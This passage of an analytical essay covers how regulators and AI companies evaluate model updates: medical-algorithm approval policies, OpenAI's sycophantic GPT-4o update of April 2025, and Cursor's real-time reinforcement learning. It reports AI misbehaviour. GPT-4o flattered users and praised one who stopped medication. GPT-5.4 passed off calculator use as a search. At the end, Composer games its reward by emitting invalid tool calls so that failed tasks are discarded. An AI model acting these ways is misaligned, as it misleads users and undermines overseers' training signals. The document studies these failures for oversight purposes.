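If the regulator compares each update with the original instead, the third one fails because it is 6 points worse. The company can keep the second version, and the extra missed cases over the same period total 380. But this rule doesn't protect later improvements. If the algorithm had first risen from 90% to 96%, an update could drop it straight to 85% and still pass.

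The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original and the last version, which is better than either comparison alone but can still let sensitivity fall too far. Suppose an algorithm's sensitivity improves from 80% to 90%. Its maker could then lower it 2 points at a time to 76%, with a small gain in specificity at each step, and every update would pass both tests. Feng and colleagues prevent this by requiring an update to be acceptable compared with every version the regulator has approved, so the best score so far on each measure sets the floor. In this example, the floor for sensitivity would be 85%, 5 points below the best score.

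Bio-creep can also occur across different companies' devices. A company can get a device onto the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already there, known as the predicate. If the predicate's maker has changed it under a plan, US law requires the comparison to use the version from before those changes. This prevents rivals from comparing their devices with versions whose updates the FDA has never reviewed individually. But once the FDA clears a later submission that includes the changes, the changed device can serve as a predicate.

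### Budgeting for bad approvals

Even with the right comparison, some bad updates will pass by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable update, a company that proposes 20 unacceptable updates has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. Statisticians use online hypothesis testing to control such errors over an open-ended series of tests.

Feng and colleagues define a bad approval as one where the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. The Bad Approval Count is the expected number of these within a recent window of $W$ time points:

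$$\text{BAC}_W(T)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=\max(1,\,T-W)}^{T} b_t\Big]$$

Here $b_t$ is 1 if the regulator makes a bad approval at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. The policy that controls this count works like the rolling error budget in Thurgood's example. The regulator sets an allowance, 0.2 in the published simulations, and each test uses up an amount equal to its chance of passing a bad update. The total for the current window can never exceed the allowance, and a test's share becomes available again once the test leaves the window. With a window of 15 months and one proposal a month, an even split gives each test about a 1.3% chance of passing a bad update, which in the long run permits roughly one bad approval every six years.

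Each proposal has to beat a series of earlier versions. The policy compares it with the oldest version first and stops at the first failure, so the extra comparisons do not use up more of the allowance. The policy can also check the same proposal several times as patient data accumulate, until a preset deadline.

A window that covers all of history would give the strongest protection, but the policy would never recover any of its allowance. Eventually it could hardly approve anything, including real improvements. A short window avoids this problem but lets errors build up over the years.

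For devices where occasional setbacks are tolerable, Feng and colleagues offer a looser standard that rewards progress. They call an approved version a benchmark if it improves on the previous benchmark without being worse on any measure. The Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios are then

$$\frac{\text{bad approvals}}{1+\text{new benchmarks}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\text{bad benchmarks}}{1+\text{new benchmarks}}$$

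where a bad benchmark is a version that only appeared to be an improvement. (Strictly, the policy controls the expected value of the top divided by the expected value of the bottom.) With a limit of 0.2 on the first ratio, a company with no new benchmarks in the window gets an allowance of 0.2 bad approvals, and a company with four gets an allowance of one.

They divide by benchmarks instead of approvals because a company could easily inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two versions, one slightly more sensitive and the other slightly more specific. Each is an acceptable update to the other, so every switch would add an approval without helping anyone.

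Good updates can offset bad ones in the ratios, as they can in a signed violation total. The count does not allow this, but it is also an incomplete measure of harm, because a version that is 6 points worse for a month counts the same as one that is 40 points worse for three years.

### What the policies did in simulations

Feng and colleagues tested six policies on simulated algorithms, running each simulation 50 times with a margin of 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity. In the first simulation, the company's proposals gradually got worse. Each was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the company alternated which measure got worse. Two updates together therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points, although each one looks like a fair trade on its own. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 time points, then switched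 between getting worse and getting better every ten time points. In the third, the company kept retraining the same kind of model on a growing set of patients.

| Policy | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Rises and falls: final sensitivity | Growing data: final sensitivity | Growing data: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | Useless | 71.1% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
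| Compare with current version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% | 84.0% |
| Compare with original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% | 84.5% |
| Control the bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% | 82.5% |
| Control the ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% | 82.5% |

Each of the simple comparisons failed in one of these simulations. Comparing updates with the current version let sensitivity fall by 7 points under gradual decline, and specificity by about as much. Comparing them with the original worked well there, but when the proposals rose and fell, it approved about 42 updates, with as many as 6.3 bad approvals in a single window on average. The two policies with error control made no bad approvals in either simulation and ended within about a point of the best policy in each.

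In the growing-data simulation, the policies with error control took longer to approve good updates. Averaged over the whole period, their sensitivity was almost 10 points lower than under approving everything. If the algorithm saw the same number of patients at each time point, that means 97 more missed cases for every 1,000 patients with the disease. A test of the final versions would hardly show this difference, because all five policies that allowed updates finished within a point of each other. The simulation exaggerates the harm from waiting, because the starting version had learned from only about 20 patients and was unusually poor. Still, a regulator that counts only bad approvals would overlook the people harmed when a good update is approved slowly.

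Feng and colleagues therefore also report what they call cumulative utility, the average score of the approved versions over the whole period. This measure is close to regret, and any evaluation of an approval policy should include it alongside the number of bad approvals.

The simulations show that bio-creep can happen under plausible rules, but not that it is common. The researchers designed the declining proposals to cause bio-creep, although they point out that a well-meaning company could produce similar proposals by making its algorithm simpler or cheaper. Few change control plans are in use, so there is little evidence yet about how real series of updates behave.

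They also concede that no automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of performance. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between. During a full review, experts could also compare the current version with the original on everything that matters to patients, including measures the policy does not track.

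### When the patients change

The main limit of these policies is that their guarantees assume a constant patient population, but hospitals buy new scanners, doctors change their habits and new diseases appear. Feng and colleagues simulated a case in which the proposed versions were worse than the current one on average but better at certain times. The policy that controls the bad approval count approved some of them when they happened to be doing well. Sensitivity under this policy ended at 63%, compared with 77% for an algorithm that never changed. Averaged over the whole period, the gap was smaller, 69% against 71%.

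Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, looked for a policy that could cope with such changes. Methods already existed for choosing among candidate versions when conditions may change in any way, even adversarially. They guarantee that the total error will not be much greater than that of the best sequence of available versions. Feng objects that the best sequence may itself be very poor. If every version a company proposes is wrong 40% of the time, a method that is also wrong 40% of the time has no regret, meaning no error beyond that of the best sequence, but it does not make patients any safer.

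Feng's method lets the system abstain from making a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss $\delta$. It uses a range of approval strategies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have worked well on recent patients. It approves only versions whose estimated error is below the loss from abstaining plus a small margin. The method guarantees that average expected loss stays at or below $\delta+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a margin chosen beforehand. For example, if a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, abstaining counts as 0.2 and the margin is 0.05, the average expected loss cannot exceed 0.25, however bad the company's proposals are. In simulations, the method abstained more when performance often dropped and approved good updates quickly when conditions were stable.

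This limits harm itself, not just harm relative to the alternatives, which makes it much more useful to a regulator. However, it depends on three assumptions. First, conditions can change by only a limited amount from one period to the next, which a pandemic might violate. Second, developers must be able to learn the true diagnosis for a random sample of patients in every period. Third, the loss from abstaining must be known, which is realistic when a radiologist will read the scan anyway but less so in a clinic that bought the software because it has no radiologist. The limit applies to an average over time, so it permits a bad month, although the first assumption makes a sudden jump less likely.

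### When treatment changes the outcome

All of these policies depend on information about which predictions were right, and sometimes that information arrives late. GRAIL, a company developing a blood test for early cancer, judges its predictions by whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. A monthly update policy could therefore approve many versions before full results were available for the first.

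A harder problem arises when doctors act on a prediction and so change the outcome. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) discusses an early warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system estimates a patient's chance of going into septic shock under standard care. When the estimate is high, doctors are more likely to give antibiotics sooner, which prevents some cases of shock.

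Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of going into shock, and an algorithm correctly predicts this. Doctors treat 80 of them, which halves the risk for those patients. Then 16 of the treated patients and 8 of the untreated ones go into shock, or 24 in total, so the records make the correct prediction look far too high. If the developer retrains the algorithm on these records, the new version will predict a 24% risk for similar patients, and doctors may treat fewer of them. A test on the same records would probably favour the new version because 24% matches the recorded outcomes, so even a strict approval policy could approve it.

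Feng, Gossmann and colleagues propose looking only at patients who did not get the extra treatment, and checking each level of predicted risk separately. The algorithm rated most of these patients as low risk, so its overall error rate among them is a poor measure of how it does on high-risk patients. Under the separate check, about 40% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% should go into shock. In the example, 8 of the 20 untreated patients do, so the check gives the right answer.

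They show that this works under either of two conditions. The first is that doctors' decisions depend only on the prediction and other information in the records, so that untreated patients are typical of their risk level. This often fails, because a doctor may notice that a patient looks unwell. The second condition allows for such judgments as long as their effect stays constant. Suppose doctors pick out the sickest patients for treatment, and only 30% of the untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% go into shock. This figure alone doesn't show whether the prediction is accurate. But if it rises to 45% the following year, the underlying risk must have risen by 15 points, since the effect of the doctors' judgments hasn't changed.

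Either condition may fail while doctors are still learning how far to trust an algorithm. Their trust also affects how long it takes to detect an error. If doctors treat 98 of every 100 high-risk patients instead of 80, the number of untreated patients whose outcomes could reveal an error falls from 20 to 2, and the monitor needs ten times as many admissions to collect the same amount of evidence. An algorithm that doctors trust too much may therefore do harm for longer before anyone notices.

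The monitor keeps a running total of the gaps between predicted and actual outcomes and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues tested it on a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. A locked version set off the alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a version they kept retraining stayed accurate. They warn that developers must keep retraining data separate from monitoring data, or the monitor's results will be invalid.

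### Borrowing measures from finance

*AEGIS* points out that a slow decline in accuracy does not count as a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture it. In the example of ten updates, the device could miss 1,100 extra cases without malfunctioning. The FDA suggests that a plan explain how the maker will track misdiagnoses that fall short of an adverse event, and when the maker would return to an earlier version. But the FDA lets the maker choose the measure.

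In January 2026, Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, proposed three measures for this purpose, two of them based on finance and the theory of online learning. The first is calibration error over time, the average gap between predicted and actual risk, recalculated at regular intervals. The second is conditional value at risk, which banks use to describe their worst losses:

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.95}(L)=\mathbb{E}\big[L \mid L\ge \text{VaR}_{0.95}\big]$$

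Here $L$ is the loss from a decision and $\text{VaR}_{0.95}$ is the level that only the worst 5% of losses reach. Suppose one algorithm delays treatment by one hour for each of 100 patients, and another delays it by 20 hours for five patients and not at all for the other 95. The average delay is one hour in both cases, but the conditional value at risk is one hour for the first and 20 hours for the second. The third measure is cumulative regret, measured against the best decisions in hindsight. Chakraborty's example is software that keeps recommending observation for slow-growing cancers. Each recommendation may look reasonable, but for some patients the delays add up until the cancer is harder to treat.

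Chakraborty illustrates the first two measures with a simulated algorithm whose patient population slowly changes over 12 months. Its AUC, a common score for how well an algorithm ranks patients by risk, stays near 0.83 throughout, but the calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.12 and the conditional value at risk from 0.08 to 0.28. Both cross their safety thresholds by month six. An algorithm can keep ranking patients well while its predicted risks become badly wrong, because adding 10 points to everyone's true risk leaves the order of the patients unchanged. Chakraborty calls this a toy example, and it is not evidence that the thresholds would work in a hospital. It also leaves out regret, the hardest of the three measures to calculate.

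Regret is hard to calculate because nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. For software that only reads scans, the maker could get around this by running the original version in the background on the same scans, without showing its results to doctors, and counting the confirmed cases that each version missed. The difference, added up over every update, is the regret against the original. This total would reveal bio-creep even if each update had passed its test, and the maker could report it separately for each group of patients. At present, outsiders often cannot check even who was in the test data. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 26 of the 168 public summaries from 2024 gave patients' race or ethnicity.

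Running the old version in the background works less well for the sepsis alarm. It would show which patients the original would have flagged, but not whether earlier treatment would have saved them. To estimate that, a hospital would need a trial that randomly assigns which version each patient's doctors see.

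## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: what an A/B test missed

Chatbot companies often test updates with randomised trials called A/B tests, in which they give the new version to randomly chosen users and compare them with users of the old one. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for anything the company measures. In April 2025 OpenAI ran such a test on an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The test users liked the update, and OpenAI released it to everyone. Within days the company withdrew the update because it flattered people and encouraged them in bad decisions.

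### From a new reward to a rollback

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes in training. OpenAI trains the model partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score its answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Other changes involved memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse.

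Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests on fixed prompts looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. Some experts who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good A/B test results and launched the update.

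Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a more specific warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to prolong conversations and to validate the user. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, which would then have lacked its most useful evidence.

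OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why approval can rise with harm

OpenAI's A/B tests track ratings, preferences between side-by-side replies, and usage patterns. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH stood out among a handful of candidates because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. These results were probably accurate, but none of them measured harm.

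A rating records how someone feels about a reply at the time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects replies that users reported after the update. One user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for speaking their truth. A user might well give that reply a thumbs-up, and any harm would come later and would not change the rating.

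A worse flaw of the return rate is that harm can raise it. Suppose flattery leads 300 more users in every 10,000 to come back each day, and draws one of them into a delusion that keeps them typing all night. The return rate rises by three percentage points, and the deluded user counts toward it. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use hurt them, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more, but either way a high return rate is poor evidence that users are well.

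The test was also less independent of the training than it looks. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to judge it, though not as the only signal in either case, so a good score showed mainly that the training had worked. Picking the most popular of several candidates added to the problem, because if flattery brings people back, the version with the highest return rate will tend to be the most flattering.

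Even a test that measured sycophancy directly would have compared the update with a poor baseline. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and those included GG. Comparing each version only with the one before it risks the same bio-creep as in medical algorithms.

### How much harm belongs to this update

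Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The investigation does not tie these cases to HH, which was in use for only a few days, and some of the problems began earlier. In March, Altman and other executives were receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide that month. According to the newsletter AI Humanist, he died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released HH.

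Exposure to HH is easier to estimate than harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. HH was in full use for about four days, if the days of release and rollback each count as half. About 290 million people would have used it if everyone visited once a week on a random day, and all 500 million if everyone visited daily. The real number was probably lower because some people used other models. If HH seriously harmed one extra person in a million, a rate invented for illustration, it seriously harmed about 290 to 500 extra people.

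The milder version may have done more harm in total than HH because it stayed in use longer. Some version of GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August, 100 days after the rollback ended. If the milder version did a tenth as much harm per day as HH, it would have done two and a half times as much in total.

To replace these guesses with an estimate, OpenAI would need the number of people who used each version on each day, and the rate of harmful replies from each version under the same grader. It would also need to know how often the grader is wrong, and what happened to a sample of users in the following weeks. Some of this data may already exist. The A/B test assigned HH to users at random, so if OpenAI still has the test conversations, it could count how often each version endorsed a delusion or a dangerous plan. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the spring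 of 2025 the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

OpenAI started publishing such rates that October. Besides its figure for psychosis and mania, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, each 0.15% is 1.2 million people, though the two groups overlap. All three figures include people in difficulty whether or not ChatGPT harmed them.

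OpenAI also estimated that a recent update to GPT-5 had cut inadequate replies in such conversations by 65% to 80%. The baseline was the GPT-5 of mid-August, so the estimate doesn't show whether users were safer than in April. In *Moral hazard*, an opinion piece in DT Next, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, criticises the lack of historical comparisons and asks for regular reports, perhaps quarterly. The measurements are also rough, as clinicians who rated the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

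### How large a test has to be

Would the A/B test have worked if OpenAI had counted harm directly? That depends on how rare the harm is. Let $p_0$ be the share of users harmed during the test under the old version and $p_1$ the share under the new one. The number of users each group needs is approximately

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting differences in both directions. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the old version caused 1 harm per 10,000 users and the new one caused 2 (both rates are invented), the formula would give about 235,000 users per group. By the end, the old version's group would have had about 24 harms and the new version's about 47, so the test would have caused roughly 24 extra harms.

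| New version's rate (old version: 1 per 10,000) | Users per group | Extra harms during the test | Extra harms if 500 million people get the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 per 10,000 | 16.5 million | 165 | 5,000 |
| 1.5 per 10,000 | 785,000 | 39 | 25,000 |
| 2 per 10,000 | 235,000 | 24 | 50,000 |
| 5 per 10,000 | 29,000 | 12 | 200,000 |

Detecting a smaller increase takes more extra harms. The figure of 24 extra harms for a doubling does not depend on how rare the harm is, because a test for a rarer harm needs proportionally more users. If the harm is death and the update doubles its rate, a test with a good chance of detecting the doubling would cause about 24 extra deaths. No company should look for fatal harms this way, which is a strong reason to test how an update behaves in dangerous situations before any real user receives it.

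The same experiment detects changes in popularity far more easily than changes in harm. About 8,000 ratings per group are enough to detect a rise in the share of thumbs-up from 70% to 72%. With 50,000 users per group, OpenAI would almost certainly notice if people liked a new version slightly more, but would miss a doubling of harm from 1 to 2 per 10,000 users about three times in four. Even if none of the 50,000 users came to harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 50,000, or 30,000 people out of 500 million.

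Using everyone still on the old version as the comparison group cuts the number of people who have to try the new one by a third or more. Measurement errors increase that number. If a grader catches only half of the harms, the test needs twice as many users and causes 47 extra harms. False alarms can increase the number more than missed harms do. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. If a grader wrongly flags 10 users in every 10,000, the test has to distinguish a rate of 11 per 10,000 from a rate of 12, which takes 1.8 million users per group and causes about 180 extra harms.

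### Guardrail metrics

Companies that run many A/B tests usually choose one or two measures they hope to improve and several that must not get worse, called guardrail metrics. An online shop might aim for more sales while requiring that pages not load more slowly. For ChatGPT, a guardrail could have been the share of replies that endorse a delusion. A higher rate of users returning to ChatGPT could not then have made up for a rise in such replies.

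A common mistake is to treat a guardrail as satisfied when the test finds no statistically significant increase. A small test rarely finds one. The company should instead set a non-inferiority margin, $\delta$, as in the tests for medical updates, and launch only if the data rule out a larger increase:

$$(\hat p_1-\hat p_0)+1.645\times \text{SE} < \delta$$

Here $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_0$ are the measured rates and SE is the standard error of their difference. If 5 people come to harm in each group of 50,000, the measured difference is zero, but the left side is still about 1 per 10,000, so the test cannot rule out a doubling of the harm rate. Under this rule, a company that runs too small a test has to delay its launch, whereas the usual rule lets it launch.

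The customary 5% false-alarm rate also makes little sense for serious harm, because a false alarm delays the company by a few weeks, while a missed harm can damage the health of thousands of people. With a 20% false-alarm rate and a test only for an increase in harm, the experiment in the example needs 85,000 users per group and causes eight or nine extra harms instead of 24.

### Looking at the data before the test is over

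A team shouldn't wait for the planned number of users if people are obviously getting hurt. But checking an ordinary statistical test repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. With a 5% false-alarm rate at each look, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five evenly spaced looks and about 25% after 20. A team that gets used to false alarms may begin to ignore alarms altogether.

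Statisticians deal with this either by planning a fixed number of looks and making each one stricter, or by using an anytime-valid test, which anyone can check as often as they like. A simple version works like a bet. Both groups are the same size, so if the two versions are equally safe, each new harm is equally likely to occur in either group. If the new version is twice as harmful, two-thirds of the harms will occur among its users. The score starts at 1. Each harm in the new group multiplies it by $\tfrac{2/3}{1/2}=\tfrac43$, and each harm in the old group by $\tfrac{1/3}{1/2}=\tfrac23$. After $a$ harms in the new group and $b$ in the old one, it is

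$$E=\left(\tfrac43\right)^{a}\left(\tfrac23\right)^{b}$$

If the versions are equally safe, the score's gains and losses balance on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The company can therefore stop the test as soon as the score reaches 20. With 16 harms in the new group and 4 in the old one, the score is 19.7, and one more harm in the new group raises it to 26.

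If harm has doubled, this test stops after about 55 harms on average, of which about 18 are extra. A fixed test that looks only for an increase causes about as many harms but misses the doubling one time in five. This test's advantage is much greater when the new version is worse than expected. If the new version is five times as harmful as the old one, the score reaches 20 after about 18 harms, about 12 of them extra. A team that waited for all 235,000 users per group would cause 94 extra harms.

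### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the company first runs an A/B test on a small share of users, then releases the new version to larger shares, checking the guardrails at each step. The extra harm is the new version's daily regret against the old one, added up until the company removes the new version. The rollout schedule determines how many users are exposed each day, and the number of days depends on how long the company takes to detect the problem and roll back the update.

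Suppose that, after full release, 100 million people use the new version each day and it harms one extra person in every 100,000, or 1,000 extra people a day. Suppose also that the company learns of each harm a week after it happens, and raises the alarm once it knows of 24 extra harms.

| Schedule | Time until the alarm | Extra harms by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 7.0 days | about 7,000 |
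| 1%, 10% and 50% for three days each, then everyone | 9.4 days | 2,230 |
| 1% for two weeks before any increase | 9.4 days | 94 |

If the rollback takes another day, it adds 1,000 harms under the first two schedules and 10 under the third. The three-day stages help less than they seem to, because the company starts the next stage before it learns of the first harms. A stage protects people only if it lasts longer than the company takes to discover harm. OpenAI released its update to all users over about a day, then monitored it for two days. A company that trains on user behaviour and ships new weights every few hours, as the makers of the coding tool Cursor have done, has even less time to discover harm.

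HH was sycophantic enough that users complained within hours, and posts mocking it spread quickly. A subtler fault could continue for months. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. As with medical updates, a slow rollout leaves users with the less safe version for longer when the new version is safer, as GPT-5 seems to have been.

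### Delayed harm, small groups and consent

A week-long test cannot detect a dependence that takes three months to develop. If only a tenth of the harm appears within a week, the test needs about 2.35 million users per group to detect a doubling of harm. During that week, 24 extra harms would appear, out of the 235 the test would eventually cause. Once everyone has the new version, no comparison group remains. A company can solve this by keeping a small random group on the old version for several months, provided the old version is not the more dangerous one. A rollback doesn't end delayed harm either, because OpenAI could restore the previous model but could not undo a decision someone had already made on HH's advice.

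Harm from flattery is also likely to fall on a minority. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the people most at risk include those prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. Suppose all the harm falls on 1% of users, and a new version raises their risk from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. Across all users, that is a rise from 1 to 2 per 10,000. If OpenAI could identify these people, a test on them alone would need only about 2,300 per group, instead of the 235,000 needed in a test on all users. But it would still cause about 23 extra harms, all to people the company knew were vulnerable. Leaving them out would protect them during the test, but at launch they would get a version that had not been tested on them.

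Simulated users avoid this dilemma, and OpenAI now uses them for conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. But simulated users cannot be harmed, so these tests measure whether the model gives bad replies, not how those replies affect people.

People in a drug trial have to agree to take part, and someone independent can usually stop the trial, but users in an A/B test rarely know that they are in one. After HH, OpenAI said it would in some cases add an "alpha" phase for people who choose to try a model early. This is better than testing on people without asking, but volunteers probably differ from other users in ways that matter. For example, someone who signs up to criticise a chatbot is unlikely to come to believe that it is a god. The volunteers also cannot consent on behalf of the hundreds of millions who get the final release. Georgetown Law lists it as an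 open question whether and how OpenAI told users who had already received HH that their conversations raised safety concerns. A notice would have been easy to send, and it might have led someone to reconsider stopping their medication.

### OpenAI's promises and its practice in 2026

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, take its testers' impressions more seriously, and announce even subtle updates. Most importantly, it promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good.

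OpenAI has kept at least its promise to measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of chatbots, also found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but the improvement was smaller than those figures might suggest, and GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The audit also found that GPT-5's behaviour had completely reversed between tests in August and October, so a single outside test soon goes out of date.

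OpenAI has acknowledged that a small A/B test shows little about rare harms. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) warns that the online estimates for sensitive conversations have "wide error bars". On deliberately difficult conversations about emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Instant broke the rules in 5.5% of cases, compared with 1.4% for the previous version. The A/B test also suggested an increase, but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI launched the model and said it would investigate further.

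By June 2026 OpenAI was also using the replay method of Williams and colleagues. It improves on the A/B test because replaying 235,000 conversations gives a large sample without exposing anyone to the candidate model. The method suits harms visible in a single reply, but it regenerates only the next reply, and the earlier ones come from the old model. It therefore cannot show a candidate drawing someone into a delusion over 50 replies. The forecasts can also be far off. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for this fault was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

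Another method is meant to find faults that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood gets worse. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. This method should work well for a chatbot that frustrates people, but it would probably have missed much of what HH did, because flattery tends to improve the user's mood.

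An update in August 2026 tested OpenAI's promise to block launches. *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers two models that replaced ChatGPT's default. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the larger model broke the rules in 9.9% of its messages, compared with 3.3% for the June version it replaced. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression but released the model, noting that undesirable replies had not increased in its online tests.

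There is a case for that decision because the simulated users were deliberately adversarial, the online tests this time looked for bad replies as well as popularity, and the new model did better than the May version, which had failed 14.8% of the time. But OpenAI had promised to act on warnings like this one even when an A/B test looked good, and it reported neither the size of the online test nor a margin of error for its result. Without those, nobody outside the company can tell whether the test could have detected a tripling.

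OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders generally cannot run the check because real conversations are private. Outsiders can instead replay public collections of chats, which is accurate enough to catch a large change. In OpenAI's experiments, forecasts from one such collection were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic.

The commercial pressure that favoured HH has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

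## Cursor's coding model: new weights every few hours

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has released new versions of its own model, Composer, as often as every five hours. By comparison, the GPT-4o versions known inside OpenAI as GG and HH came out about a month apart. Composer is an agent that reads a developer's files, edits them and runs commands. Cursor has since become part of SpaceX, which renamed the tool Grok Build in November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

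### From users' reactions to new weights

Cursor first learned from users this way with Tab, a feature that suggests the next edit as a developer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

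$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a version and collecting the reactions took 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. Mistakes in this setting are usually cheap because the developer sees each suggestion before accepting it.

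In March 2026 Cursor announced that it was doing the same with Composer, which can change many files at once. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor serves a checkpoint to users and records billions of tokens (fragments of words) from their sessions. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor's software turns these records into rewards based, for example, on whether the user kept an edit or sent an unhappy reply. A training program then calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

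The method depends on fast updates because it has to train each version on reactions to that same version. After each update, the older reactions are to a model that users no longer have. Jackson and colleagues say that training on older data would be harder and would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A slow staged rollout, which would have limited the harm from HH, therefore works against this kind of learning.

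Cursor reported that in A/B tests on Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are useful improvements, but none of them measures harm. A developer may keep an edit that contains a security hole because nobody has noticed it. Cursor also gave no sample sizes or margins of error.

Pre-release tests may not fill this gap. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), about the next model in the series, describes a main test built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Smaller tests cover ambiguous requests, instruction following, unwanted edits, code quality and interruptions. The report doesn't mention any test for security flaws or for damage such as deleted files.

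### Two faults in the reward

Composer reads files and runs commands by sending structured instructions called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then began sending invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing.

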